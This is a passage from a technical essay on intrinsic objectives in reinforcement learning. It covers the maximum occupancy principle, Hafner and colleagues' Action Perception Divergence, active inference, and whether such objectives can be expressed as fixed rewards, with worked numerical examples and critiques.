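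At each step, the agent receives a reward of $-\alpha \ln \pi(a \mid s) - \beta \ln p(s' \mid s, a)$, which is larger for rare actions and rare transitions. An agent can't keep this reward high by repeating one rare action, because the action would stop being rare. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call a reward intrinsic if it depends in this way on the agent's policy or on the transition probabilities, and extrinsic if it depends only on the state and the action.

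Entropy adds up over time because the probabilities of successive steps multiply, and logarithms turn products into sums. An agent that chooses evenly among three doors and then between two corridors has six equally likely paths, and $\ln 6 = \ln 3 + \ln 2$. In a 2022 preprint of the same paper, the researchers prove that $-k \ln p$, with $k$ positive, is the only measure of occupancy that falls as the transition probability $p$ rises, changes smoothly and adds up step by step.

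The proof also assumes that occupancy depends only on the probability of a transition, so a new place counts no more than a familiar one that the agent was equally likely to reach. An agent wandering randomly around an empty hall scores as well on its hundredth visit as on its first, so the principle is not a theory of curiosity in the ordinary sense.

Because the total is a sum, the value of a state equals what the agent earns now plus the discounted value of wherever it goes next. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the best value and the best policy are

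$$V^*(s) = \ln \sum_a \exp\big(\gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V^*(s') \mid s, a]\big), \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V^*(s') \mid s, a]\big)}{\exp\big(V^*(s)\big)}$$

A program can solve the first equation by guessing a value for every state, computing the right-hand side from those guesses, and repeating with the new values until they settle. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this always leads to the same solution. The second equation makes an action more probable the better its prospects are. If all actions have equal prospects, the agent chooses at random.

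### Why the agent looks for food

The agent looks for food to avoid terminal states, which it can never leave, even though neither equation has a term for food. Suppose the agent loses energy at every step and can't move once it has none. Its only available action is then to stay where it is, so its entropy is zero forever and the state has a value of zero.

An exhausted agent has four possible moves. One reaches food, after which the agent will always have four safe moves, and the other three lead to starvation. With $\gamma = 0.9$, life after the food is worth $\ln 4 / (1 - 0.9)$, or 13.86, and discounting it by one step gives 12.48. Choosing at random gives 1.39 now and a one-in-four chance of that future, for a total of 4.51. Going straight to the food gives nothing now but guarantees the full 12.48. Under the best policy, the agent makes a fatal move only about once in 87,000 times.

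The result depends on foresight, since the same agent goes to the food only 28% of the time when $\gamma = 0.1$. Kiefer likewise attributes the apparently goal-directed behaviour to the long-term part of the objective, which balances the tendency to maximise entropy at every step.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in a simulated world of four rooms, each 5 × 5 squares, with narrow openings between them and food in one corner of each room. The agent could stay still or move to any adjacent or diagonal square, which gave it nine actions away from the walls. Each step used one unit of energy, and the agent could store up to 100. In the main run, each visit to food added 10 units, and the researchers set $\beta = 0$, so only the variety of actions counted.

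They compared this agent with two others over 50,000 steps. One moved entirely at random. The other maximised a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive, plus a food bonus 100,000 times smaller. The researchers made this reward agent act randomly 45% of the time, and it still survived as long as the occupancy agent.

The occupancy agent entered all four rooms, and it visited every square unless each meal provided little energy. When its energy was low, it headed for food with little or no variation. The reward agent spent most of its time near one food source, and the random agent starved before it explored much of the world.

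In further runs, the researchers changed how much energy the occupancy agent could store. The agent ate often when the store was small and ignored food most of the time when it was large, as one would expect if food is only a means to an end.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, made food harder to find. Their 5 × 5 grid had food sources in two opposite corners, which emptied and refilled at random. The agent could tell whether a source held food only by going there, so they included its beliefs about the food in its state. The agent roamed between the two sources when it had more than about half of its maximum energy, and went for food more directly when it had less. It travelled between them 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for an agent based on the free energy principle, which favours preferred states and informative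 observations. The two agents lived about equally long, and their choices were about equally random.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote say that the maximum occupancy principle has no parameter to tune. This is true of their comparison, where the rival agent had an extra setting for randomness, but someone still has to choose $\gamma$ and the ratio of $\beta$ to $\alpha$. Both affected behaviour when Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms noisy, so that every action there moved the agent to a random neighbouring square. Agents spent more time in the noisy room when $\beta$ was larger, and less when $\gamma$ was larger, because they couldn't reliably get food there.

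### Empowerment and information gain as variants

Moreno-Bote and colleagues treat several other intrinsic objectives as variations on the same formula. For empowerment this requires an approximation, because mutual information doesn't add up over time as entropy does. Suppose that after its first action, an agent lands in one of two rooms with equal probability. In the left room it presses one of two buttons at random, and in the right room it always sits down. Its second action reveals which room it was in, and this provides 0.69 nats of information about the path as a whole. Adding up the information between each action and its immediate result leaves this out.

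Making $\beta$ negative gives an approximation that does add up. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -1$, each step earns

$$H[a \mid s] - H[s' \mid s, a]$$

Under the approximation, the agent gains from varied actions and loses from unpredictable results. Realised empowerment has the same second term, but its first term is $H[s' \mid s]$, the variety of outcomes. For the lamp with a working switch, both give 0.69 nats if the agent flips the switch half the time. If someone disconnects the switch, realised empowerment falls to zero, but the approximation still gives 0.69 nats because the agent's actions are as varied as before.

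For information gain, "state" means what the agent knows or believes, and $\beta$ is large. The agent then favours actions that could change its beliefs in several ways. This works well for the card in the closed box, where the entropy of the agent's next belief equals the information gain both before and after the agent has looked.

The approximation is worse when observations are weak. Suppose an observation will move the agent's belief in "black" from 50% to either 51% or 49%, with equal probability. The information gain is only about 0.0002 nats, but the entropy of the next belief is still 0.69 nats, because entropy depends on how many different beliefs might follow and not on how far apart they are.

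These derivations resemble one another, but evidence for one objective may not apply to another. In Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' four-room world, an agent that maximised five-step empowerment went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food.

### Whether reward maximisers repeat themselves

The claim that reward maximisers collapse into repetition starts from the standard result that, if the reward function is fixed and the agent observes everything relevant, there is a best policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Moreno-Bote and colleagues illustrate this with a dish-washing robot whose behaviour becomes more rigid as it learns.

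However, the state can include the agent's own condition. If it includes hunger, a fixed policy can be to eat when hungry and explore when full. If it also includes the time since the agent last visited each room, a reward for visiting neglected rooms would keep the agent moving among all of them indefinitely, though anyone who knew the state could predict every step. A best policy can therefore be predictable, as the standard result allows, and still produce varied behavior.

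The result also depends on the agent observing enough to tell different situations apart. Suppose two rooms look identical to a robot without memory, and the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other. A robot that always turns left can never leave the second room, while one that chooses at random will eventually leave either. A reward for getting out would therefore favour random behaviour.

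The four-room simulation is a partial reply, because the reward agent's state included its energy and it still stayed near one food source. But once the agent was safe, going elsewhere earned it no extra reward. Its random actions may also have kept it there, since an agent that moves at random 45% of the time, whether hungry or full, is safer close to food. The experiment tested only a reward for survival, and other rewards could produce more travel.

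The agents still differ in predictability. In another simulation, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put a "mouse" in a world with a pursuing "cat", where the mouse could lure the cat around an obstacle and then reach the food. The occupancy agent circled the obstacle about equally often in each direction. An agent rewarded for staying alive strongly preferred to go clockwise, doing so in up to 90% of its circuits, even though it also took some random actions.

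Moreno-Bote and colleagues object to the suggestion that an animal might have many rewards, because researchers would then have more unknown reward functions to discover. This appeal to simplicity is reasonable and gives some support to the maximum occupancy principle as an explanation of varied behaviour, but it doesn't show that reward maximisation can't produce such behaviour.

### Preferences that come with the set-up

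The principle is also less free of built-in preferences than it first appears. If $n(s)$ is the number of actions available in state $s$, and $u$ is the policy that chooses evenly among them, then

$$H[a \mid s] = \ln n(s) - \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,u(\cdot \mid s)\big]$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. It is $\ln 9$, or 2.20, for a living agent with nine actions, and zero for a dead one. By the researchers' own definition, this is an extrinsic reward for being alive and having room to move. The second term penalises any departure from choosing at random.

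Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tried the second term alone in the four-room world, and the agent died very quickly. An agent that always chooses evenly among its available actions gets the best possible score, zero, whether it is alive or dead, so it has no reason to avoid starving. The original agent's tendency to stay alive therefore comes from $\ln n(s)$.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues answer that terminal states are constraints on the objective rather than a second objective. They also deny that an infinite penalty for death would have the same effect. They say it would produce a fixed policy that stays as far from danger as possible, whereas the maximum occupancy principle produces varied behaviour within safe limits.

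A reward for survival is indeed not equivalent to the intrinsic objective, because it leaves out the preference for random choice. The claim about an infinite penalty is less convincing. In a world without accidents, every path that avoids death also avoids the penalty, so the penalty alone gives the agent no reason to keep its distance from deadly states.

Describing terminal states as constraints makes most sense for animals, because starvation is a fact about their bodies. Rafiee and Sutton (2026) ask in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* whether an agent's criteria for success come from the agent itself or from outside. In the enactive theories of mind they discuss, the criteria come from a living system's need to maintain itself. The simulated agents are somewhere in between. The researchers did not reward the occupancy agent for eating, but they wrote the rule that an agent without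 energy can never act again.

The list of available actions can also introduce preferences. Suppose an agent can only press buttons, and one room has a single button while another has two that do the same thing. The agent's action entropy is zero in the first room and up to 0.69 nats in the second, so it would prefer the second room, although nothing more varied happens there. Moreno-Bote and colleagues themselves describe an extreme case in which a gambler finds a roulette wheel with an enormous number of possible bets and plays forever.

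Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues connect the changing number of actions with affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the actions a situation makes possible. They don't address how an agent would find out which actions are available. When they gave the agent nine actions in every living state, including next to walls, its behaviour in the four rooms changed. Empowerment avoids the problem of the two buttons, because a second button with the same effect gives the agent no more influence over what happens next.

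## The view that both lie on one spectrum

Hafner and colleagues describe an agent by two probability distributions, one for what actually happens and one for what the agent tries to bring about. The agent's objective is to minimize the divergence between them. When a designer writes a reward for one task, the target distribution is narrow, with most of its probability on the few outcomes the designer wants. The target is general if the agent instead aims at whatever a flexible model of the world can learn to predict. Information gain, empowerment and similar quantities are then part of the divergence, so designers don't have to add them separately.

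### The actual distribution and the target

The framework divides everything uncertain about an agent and its surroundings into sensory inputs, $x$, and latent variables, $z$. A latent variable is any other quantity inside the agent's model or policy, such as a belief about where the charger is, a parameter of the agent's model of the world, or an action.

The actual distribution $p_\phi(x,z)$ gives the probability of each combination of inputs and latent variables. The symbol $\phi$ stands for everything that training can change directly, such as the parameters of the policy and of the agent's beliefs. The target distribution $\tau(x,z)$ covers the same combinations and gives more probability to those the agent should prefer. The Action Perception Divergence (APD) is the KL divergence from what actually happens to the target, and training makes it as small as possible:

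$$\min_\phi \mathrm{KL}\big[p_\phi(x,z)\,\|\,\tau(x,z)\big] = \min_\phi\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\tau(x,z)\big] - H[x,z]\Big)$$

The right-hand side shows that the agent can lower the divergence either by making outcomes that are probable under the target happen more often or by keeping everything in the system varied. Hafner and colleagues describe this as "optimize a function but don't be too confident".

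Suppose an agent without latent variables chooses among three inputs, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The designer turns these rewards into a target by giving an input with reward $r$ a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, so the three probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The table compares how three policies perform, first with these rewards and then with every reward multiplied by five.

| Policy | Average reward | Input entropy | APD | APD, rewards × 5 |
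|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best input | 2 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.007 |
| Each input equally often | 1 | 1.10 | 0.31 | 3.9 |
| 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.58 | 0.83 | 0 | 1.3 |

With the original rewards, always taking the best input is worse than choosing at random, because it gains one unit of reward but loses 1.10 nats of variety. The best policy matches the target, so it takes the worst input 9% of the time. After the multiplication, the target gives the best input a probability of 0.993, so an agent that always takes it loses almost nothing.

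Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how a reward maximiser behaves, because the best policy stays the same. For an agent that minimises APD, the size of the rewards determines how much weight the agent gives to variety. If every reward is zero, the target is uniform and the agent maximises input entropy, which is one end of the spectrum. As the rewards grow, its behaviour approaches pure reward maximisation at the other end.

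### How an information term appears

Adding a latent variable brings in information. Any joint distribution can be factored in two ways, so we can write $p(x,z)$ as $p(x)\,p(z\mid x)$ and $\tau(x,z)$ as $\tau(z)\,\tau(x\mid z)$. Substituting both into the KL divergence and regrouping the logarithms gives

$$\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,\tau] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(z\mid x) + \ln p(x) - \ln\tau(z) - \ln\tau(x\mid z)\big]$$

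$$= \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z\mid x)\,\|\,\tau(z)\big]}_{\text{preference term}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\tau(x\mid z) - \ln p(x)\big]}_{\text{information term}}$$

The preference term is a penalty that grows as the latent variables move away from values that are likely under the target. The information term is a benefit that compares how well the target predicts the inputs from the latent variables with how predictable the inputs are without them. It is at most the mutual information $I[x;z]$, and it reaches that value when the target's predictions of $x$ from $z$ are exactly right. Exchanging $x$ and $z$ in the same steps gives a preference term over inputs and an information term about latent variables.

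Whether the agent seeks information depends on the target. In a poster on the framework, Hafner and colleagues contrast factorised targets, which treat inputs and latent variables as independent, with expressive targets, which contain or can learn the dependence between them. For a factorised target, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,\tau] = \mathrm{KL}[p(x)\,\|\,\tau(x)] + \mathrm{KL}[p(z)\,\|\,\tau(z)] + I[x;z]$$

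Mutual information only counts against the agent here. Suppose the target for a lamp and its switch makes both lamp states and both switch movements equally likely, with the lamp state independent of the switch movement. An agent that controls the lamp perfectly receives a penalty of 0.69 nats for that control, and disconnecting the switch from the lamp would improve its score.

### Beliefs about the past, actions for the future

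At any moment the agent has already received some inputs, $x_<$, and can still influence others, $x_>$. The derivation that Hafner and colleagues count among their main contributions splits the divergence at that moment:

$$\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,\tau] \le \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}[p(z\mid x_<)\,\|\,\tau(z)]}_{\text{simplicity}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\ln\tau(x_<\mid z) - \ln p(x_<)]}_{\text{representation learning}}$$

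$$\qquad + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}[p(x_>\mid x_<,z)\,\|\,\tau(x_>\mid x_<)]}_{\text{control}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\ln\tau(z\mid x) - \ln p(z\mid x_<)]}_{\text{exploration}}$$

Suppose a robot's charger is equally likely to be in the kitchen or the hall, and $z$ is its location. The robot's camera has shown a cable running towards the kitchen, which makes the kitchen 80% likely. The robot can't change those images, so it can only lower the past terms by changing its belief. Moving from 50% to 80% gains 0.19 nats. This is representation learning, which means finding latent variables that account for inputs already received. About 0.50 nats of uncertainty remain. Opening the kitchen door would remove all of it, while looking at a blank wall would remove none, so the exploration term favours the door. The two gains add up to $\ln 2$, the robot's uncertainty before it saw anything.

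Perception and action therefore reduce the same divergence, perception by bringing the agent's beliefs into line with the world and action by bringing the world into line with the target. Hafner and colleagues conclude that a designer who trains an agent to form representations should also give it the matching exploration term, because otherwise the agent will optimise one objective for the past and another for the future.

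Some latent variables have no past term. Once the robot has turned left, it knows that it did, so it can't improve its belief about the turn. Actions and skills become known as the agent carries them out, so they contribute only to the future term. Hidden states and model parameters never become inputs, so they contribute to both terms.

### Familiar objectives as special cases

Each objective follows from a choice of latent variable and a choice of target.

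| Objective | Latent variable | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward plus input entropy | None | Proportional to exp(reward) |
| Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning | Actions | exp(reward) × the environment's own dynamics × a fixed distribution over actions |
| Empowerment | Actions | Even over inputs × a predictor of actions from inputs |
| Skill discovery | Skills | A fixed distribution over actions × a predictor of skills from inputs |
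| Information gain | Model parameters, hidden states or policy parameters | A prior over the latent variable × a prediction of inputs from it |

The three-input agent is an example of the task reward case. Its policy is deterministic, meaning it has no random action variable, so all the variety is in the inputs. Researchers had already studied this objective under the name KL control. The input entropy pushes the agent towards inputs it rarely gets, and Hafner and colleagues regard this as an inherent part of the objective, not just an aid to exploration.

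**Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning** is a common method that rewards an agent for doing its task while keeping its actions as random as possible. It treats actions as latent variables. Because the target contains the environment's own dynamics, the terms for how the environment behaves cancel, and the agent minimises

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p_\phi(a_t\mid x_{1:t},a_{1:t-1})\,\|\,\tau(a_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}[r(x_t)]$$

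When $\tau(a_t)$ is uniform, the first term becomes a bonus for varied actions. The agent explores by acting randomly and gets no bonus for unusual inputs.

The maximum occupancy principle also fits this view when it counts only the variety of actions. Apart from discounting, it is then maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with a uniform $\tau(a_t)$ and a built-in reward of $\ln n(s)$ for having $n(s)$ actions available.

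For **empowerment**, the latent variables are again actions, but the target includes a reverse predictor, which infers the agent's actions from its inputs before and after them. The information term is large when these predictions are accurate, so the agent benefits from actions with distinguishable effects. Hafner and colleagues extend the usual measure from a single later input to the whole sequence of future inputs and actions. The extended measure includes influence that actions have only in combination, as in Belikov's example of two binary choices.

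A skill is a label that the policy follows for many steps, such as "go to the far corner". In **skill discovery**, the reverse predictor guesses the label from the inputs. If an agent has four equally frequent skills and their results always look different, the information term is $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats. If two of the four lead to the same corner, the term drops to 1.04 nats. Training therefore spreads the skills over different behaviours without a designer specifying which ones to learn.

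For **information gain**, the target is a model that predicts inputs from something the agent doesn't know, and the agent's behavior depends on what that unknown is. If it is hidden states, the agent opens doors to see what is behind them. If it is model parameters, the agent works out the rules of its environment, and if it is policy parameters, the agent tries out ways of behaving until it knows which is best. Such an agent looks for varied inputs that it can learn to predict, and not, as is often assumed, for large prediction errors as such.

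A designer can add a task to any of these targets by multiplying the target by exp(reward). This combines reward with curiosity in a single target instead of a sum of separately invented bonuses.

### Niches and optional rewards

A target that predicts inputs from latent variables is a model of the world. Hafner and colleagues therefore treat an agent's model as its preferences, so the agent tries to bring about the inputs that are probable under its model. It changes its surroundings, or moves, until what it senses fits the model.

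They call the end point of this process a niche, a term borrowed from ecology. A niche is a range of situations in which the agent can predict its inputs well and remain despite disturbances. Its size depends on the model. A thermostat-like model that predicts only a temperature of 20 degrees leads to a very small niche. A model that can account for streets, forests and kitchens leads to a large one, and the agent has to visit all of them to match the model's distribution.

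Matching a broad distribution avoids a problem with minimising surprise, the objective in some earlier work. An agent that minimises surprise seeks the most predictable inputs, and in a world without disturbances it can do this trivially, for example by staying in a dark room. An agent that matches a broad distribution can't succeed this way, because staying in one place leaves most of the distribution unvisited.

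Hafner and colleagues draw their boldest claim from this, that designing more expressive world models is a path to highly adaptive agents "while rendering task rewards optional". Because its model is good, the agent would learn about the world, seek out what it can learn, and keep itself able to continue.

Hafner's later agent DreamerV3 learns a world model and practises inside it. It learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from sparse task rewards, in training runs of 17 days. In an interview on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, Hafner said he hadn't expected this to be possible without human data or a very strong intrinsic objective for exploration. He also said that no intrinsic objective yet worked without adjustment in an environment like Minecraft.

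Its successor, Dreamer 4, has a much more expressive world model. Hafner explained in another TalkRL interview that it learned the game from 2,500 hours of recorded human play and trained its policy entirely inside that model. He and his colleagues still divided the route to a diamond into about 20 tasks, such as chopping trees and crafting a pickaxe, and used events logged in the recordings to specify a reward for each.

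Neither agent minimises APD with its world model as the target, so they don't refute the claim. They do suggest that task rewards are "optional" only in the sense that an agent may do something interesting without them. A designer who wants diamonds still has to specify that goal, with a reward or in some other way, because a world model in which diamonds are one object among hundreds gives an agent no special reason to dig for them.

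### Active inference

The framework descends from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which has been influential in theories of the brain. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, describes the principle as a general mathematical theory of systems that maintain a separation from their environment. Its central postulate is that we can regard complex systems as forming approximate beliefs about the causes of their inputs and, in doing so, minimising a quantity called variational free energy.

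Variational free energy is what remains of the APD when the agent can't influence its inputs. The entropy of the inputs is then a constant, and dropping it leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z\mid x)\,\|\,\tau(z)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ln\tau(x\mid z)\big]$$

This is low when beliefs stay close to the prior and still predict the inputs well. For perception, then, the two theories agree.

They differ in how the agent chooses actions. Active inference, which applies the free energy principle to choosing actions, also treats the agent's model as its preferences, but it uses a quantity called expected free energy. According to Hafner and colleagues, who include Friston and his collaborator Thomas Parr, expected free energy lacks the input entropy that the APD contains. An active inference agent therefore seeks inputs that are probable under its model, while an APD agent tries to make the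 distribution of its inputs match the model's. If the three inputs above had probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 under the model and the agent had nothing left to learn, an active inference agent would take the first input every time, while an APD agent would keep taking all three.

The paper acknowledges that this comparison is hypothetical, because an agent in a complex environment is unlikely ever to finish learning. A second, more practical difference is in how actions are chosen. Typical versions of active inference calculate the expected free energy of every possible sequence of actions, and four actions over ten steps give about a million sequences. APD instead optimises the policy and the beliefs together, using the kind of optimisation that deep reinforcement learning already performs at large scale.

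### Where information seeking comes from

A related analysis isolates the part of the formula that produces curiosity. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, compare two ways of pursuing a desired distribution over observations, $\tilde p(o)$. An **evidence objective** maximises the average of $\ln\tilde p(o)$, so the agent aims for the most desired observations. A **divergence objective** minimises the KL divergence from the expected observations to the desired ones. The relation between them is

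$$\text{divergence} = -\,\text{evidence} - H[o]$$

To show the effect, they took a desired distribution with two peaks, at 1 and 4, and fitted a second distribution to it under each objective. The evidence objective produced a single very sharp spike at the highest point, while the divergence objective reproduced both peaks almost exactly.

The entropy term is where information comes in. If the observations depend on a hidden cause $z$, then

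$$H[o] = I[o;z] + H[o\mid z]$$

An agent that keeps its future observations varied therefore gains from observations that tell it something about $z$. Evidence objectives have no term that rewards this variety. Millidge and colleagues use this difference to classify existing methods. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning derives from an evidence objective, which is why its exploration is random. KL control uses a divergence objective, but researchers have applied it only where the agent observes the whole state, so there has been no hidden state to learn about. The APD is an upper bound on the divergence objective. With a suitable choice of the two distributions, it equals the divergence objective for action plus variational free energy for perception.

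Their derivation also yields a counterpart to empowerment. This objective favours future observations that reveal something about the past. For example, a rat that has pulled a lever but doesn't know which of two doors it unlocked would try the doors.

The paper goes too far in saying that evidence objectives effectively require an agent to *minimise* information gain. If an agent desires two observations equally, the evidence objective has the same value however the agent divides its time between them, so it doesn't favour less variety or less information. An agent with an evidence objective will also seek information that it can use. If it earns a reward for naming the colour of a hidden card, looking first raises its chance of success from a half to one. Divergence objectives also give the agent a reason to look when its reward doesn't depend on the colour.

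Millidge and colleagues suggest that divergence objectives could explain probability matching in human choice. When one option wins 90% of the time and another 10%, many people choose the second about a tenth of the time. They win about 82% of the time, but would win 90% if they always chose the first. Millidge and colleagues write that minimising a divergence gives precisely this behaviour, which is true if the desired distribution over the two options is 90 to 10. If the desired distribution is instead proportional to exp(average reward), with a win worth 1, the split is 69 to 31. The theory therefore explains why people spread their choices, but it gives the observed proportions only if the rewards are scaled to fit them.

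### Noise counts as much as knowledge

The last equation for $H[o]$ also shows a weakness in the derivation of curiosity. Input entropy consists of information and noise, and an agent that maximises the total has no reason to prefer information to noise, so the noisy-television problem returns. If the target makes both colours equally likely at every step, the random screen scores higher on the divergence objective than the card in the closed box, because over ten steps the screen supplies 6.9 nats of entropy and the card only 0.69.

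Empowerment has the same problem. The table gives the two parts of the APD for one step, assuming that the reverse predictor has learned to predict actions as well as possible, preferences over inputs are even, and the agent chooses between two actions at random.

| Situation | Control term | Empowerment term | APD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp with a working switch | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Random screen, disconnected switch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
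| Lamp that is always lit, disconnected switch | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The agent gets 0.69 nats for influence from the working switch, but the control term subtracts the same amount, because the lamp is no longer uncertain once the agent has acted. In general, the two parts add up to a constant minus the input entropy. An agent that minimises the whole divergence will therefore avoid the lamp that never changes, but will be indifferent between controlling a lamp and watching noise.

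Hafner and colleagues answer that the agent avoids inputs that are inherently unpredictable *given its model class*. If the model can only make confident predictions, say 90% for one colour, the random screen incurs a penalty of 0.51 nats per step, and the agent has a reason to leave. But a more expressive model can represent a fair coin. Once it has learned the odds, it fits the screen perfectly and the penalty disappears. Improving the world model, which Hafner and colleagues propose as the route to large niches, can thus remove the agent's reason to avoid noise.

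Designers can avoid the difficulty by using the information term alone, as most methods for empowerment and information gain do, but then they are no longer minimising the APD. Active inference handles the difficulty better. The formulas in Millidge and colleagues imply that, when the agent's beliefs are accurate, expected free energy equals the divergence objective plus $H[o\mid z]$, the noise that remains when the hidden cause is known. This extra term cancels the benefit of noise, so the agent prefers the card to the screen. The drawback, which Hafner and colleagues point out, is that the agent settles on its single most probable input when there is nothing more to learn.

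### How plain reward fits in

The most common objective in reinforcement learning, expected reward with no bonus for variety, is the hardest to place on the spectrum. A target proportional to exp(reward) always brings input entropy with it. To remove the entropy, Hafner and colleagues use the target

$$\tau_\phi(x) \propto e^{r(x)}\,p_\phi(x)$$

which contains $p_\phi$, the distribution that the agent's own behaviour produces. The two copies of $p_\phi$ cancel in the divergence and leave $-\mathbb{E}[r]$.

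This works as algebra, but the target changes whenever the agent changes its policy, so it no longer describes a fixed set of preferences. It must also remain unnormalised (its values need not add up to 1). In the three-input example, the "divergence" of always taking the best input is then −2, though a KL divergence between two probability distributions can't be negative. If we rescale the target so that its values do add up to 1, the divergence becomes $\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{r}] - \mathbb{E}[r]$, which is zero both for an agent that always takes the best input and for one that always takes the worst.

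Active inference can be made to fit in a similar way. According to the paper, the APD becomes expected free energy when the target includes the input entropy of the actual system. That many objectives fit is unsurprising if designers can include in the target any term they want to cancel.

The other way to reach expected reward is to make the target increasingly sharp. The entropy of three inputs can't exceed 1.10 nats, so it matters less as the rewards grow. Millidge and colleagues likewise find that evidence and divergence objectives coincide when the desired distribution has a single extreme peak. This method needs no moving target and better supports the idea of a spectrum, with plain reward maximisation at the end as a limit that agents with finite rewards approach.

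### One line or several dimensions

Multiplying the rewards makes a target sharper or flatter. It doesn't make the target more or less expressive, which depends on whether the target links inputs to latent variables. A designer can choose the two separately:

| | Target treats inputs and actions separately | Target links inputs to actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Flat over inputs** | Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with zero reward, which gives random actions | Empowerment |
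| **Sharp over inputs** | Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with large rewards | Empowerment with a large task reward |

The spectrum from narrow rewards to general information seeking runs diagonally across this table, from the bottom left to the top right. The other two corners are equally valid. An agent can be strict about its task and still prefer to do it through actions with recognisable effects, and an agent with no task can be incurious.

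The poster describes the framework as a *map* of possible objectives, arranged by latent variable, by whether the target is factorised, and by the measure of divergence. This is more accurate than a line. The choice of measure also affects the result. For example, swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence would give an agent that never took the third input an infinite divergence instead of a modest one, because the target gives that input some probability.

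We can describe any agent as minimising a divergence by taking its actual distribution as the target, which makes the divergence zero. An agent that walks in circles, for example, perfectly matches a target for walking in circles. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that, without limits on the targets, the framework "can describe any system". This generality is useful for comparing objectives in a common language, as they say, but it also means that we learn nothing about an agent from finding that it minimises *some* APD.

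The narrower, substantive hypothesis is that intelligent agents use especially expressive models as their targets. The authors leave it to future work, which could study artificial agents with expressive world models or fit the framework to animal behaviour. Their paper contains derivations but no experiments. They point to many successful methods that fit the framework, but the inventors arrived at these methods separately, and usually with only some of the terms. A direct test would be to train agents in the same environments on the whole divergence and on its separate parts, then compare what they learn.

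## Whether an intrinsic objective is just another reward

A designer can write a reward for almost anything a predictable agent does. Take any deterministic policy $\pi$ and define

$$r(s,a) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An agent maximizes its total reward only by following $\pi$ in every state it reaches. For a curious robot that explores a building by opening the nearest unopened door until none is left, this recipe gives a reward that produces the same behaviour.

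The recipe works for any deterministic policy, so it establishes very little. The designer has to know the whole policy before writing the reward, and the reward is useless in a building with a different floor plan. Nobody could tell from the reward whether the robot is drawing a map or looking for a missing person.

A more serious claim is that a reward can replace an intrinsic objective without anyone working out the best behaviour first. The reward would have to make the same policies best. Fixed rewards on states can fail to do this even in a world of two rooms.

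### Half the time in each room

Suppose an agent can stay in its room or cross to the other at each step, and should spend half its time in each. Let $p$ be the share of its time in the left room. If the rooms have fixed rewards $r_L$ and $r_R$, the average reward per step is

$$p\,r_L + (1-p)\,r_R = r_R + p\,(r_L - r_R)$$

This is a straight line in $p$. If one room has a higher reward, the agent does best by never leaving it. If the rewards are equal, the line is flat and every $p$ is equally good. So no choice of rewards makes $p = 0.5$ the only optimum.

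Input entropy has that optimum. If the agent senses only which room it is in, the entropy is $-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is zero at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ and has a single peak of 0.69 nats at $p = 1/2$.

A reward that also depends on actions comes closer to expressing the goal of dividing time equally between the rooms. If the reward is 1 for crossing and 0 for staying, the agent crosses at every step and spends equal time in each room. But an agent that spends two steps in each room before crossing also meets the goal, and it receives only half as much reward, because the reward favors frequent crossing, which isn't part of the goal.

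If the objective is the entropy of room and action together, no fixed reward on rooms and actions is equivalent to it. With four combinations, the maximum entropy is $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, and the agent reaches it only by tossing a fair coin at every step. A deterministic policy uses one action per room and gets at most 0.69 nats. Any fixed reward has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic, but only a random policy is optimal for this objective. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) use this contrast in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* to prove that some objectives have no equivalent fixed reward. Like the preference for a coin toss between two meals, this objective ranks a random choice above both of its options, which violates the independence condition behind the reward hypothesis.

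### Objectives over the whole distribution of visits

These examples belong to a large family. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, study objectives that depend only on how often a policy visits each state:

$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

The distribution $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of its time that the agent spends in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. With an ordinary reward, the objective is a weighted sum of these shares, $\sum_s r(s)\,d_\pi(s)$. Hazan and colleagues also allow nonlinear functions, such as the entropy of $d_\pi$ or its KL divergence from a distribution the designer chooses.

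Zahavy and colleagues consider how often the agent takes each action in each state, and include any goal of minimising a convex function of these frequencies. One example is imitation, where the agent tries to visit each state as often as an expert does. Another is maximising reward under a limit on the average of some quantity, such as the taxi firm's limit on energy.

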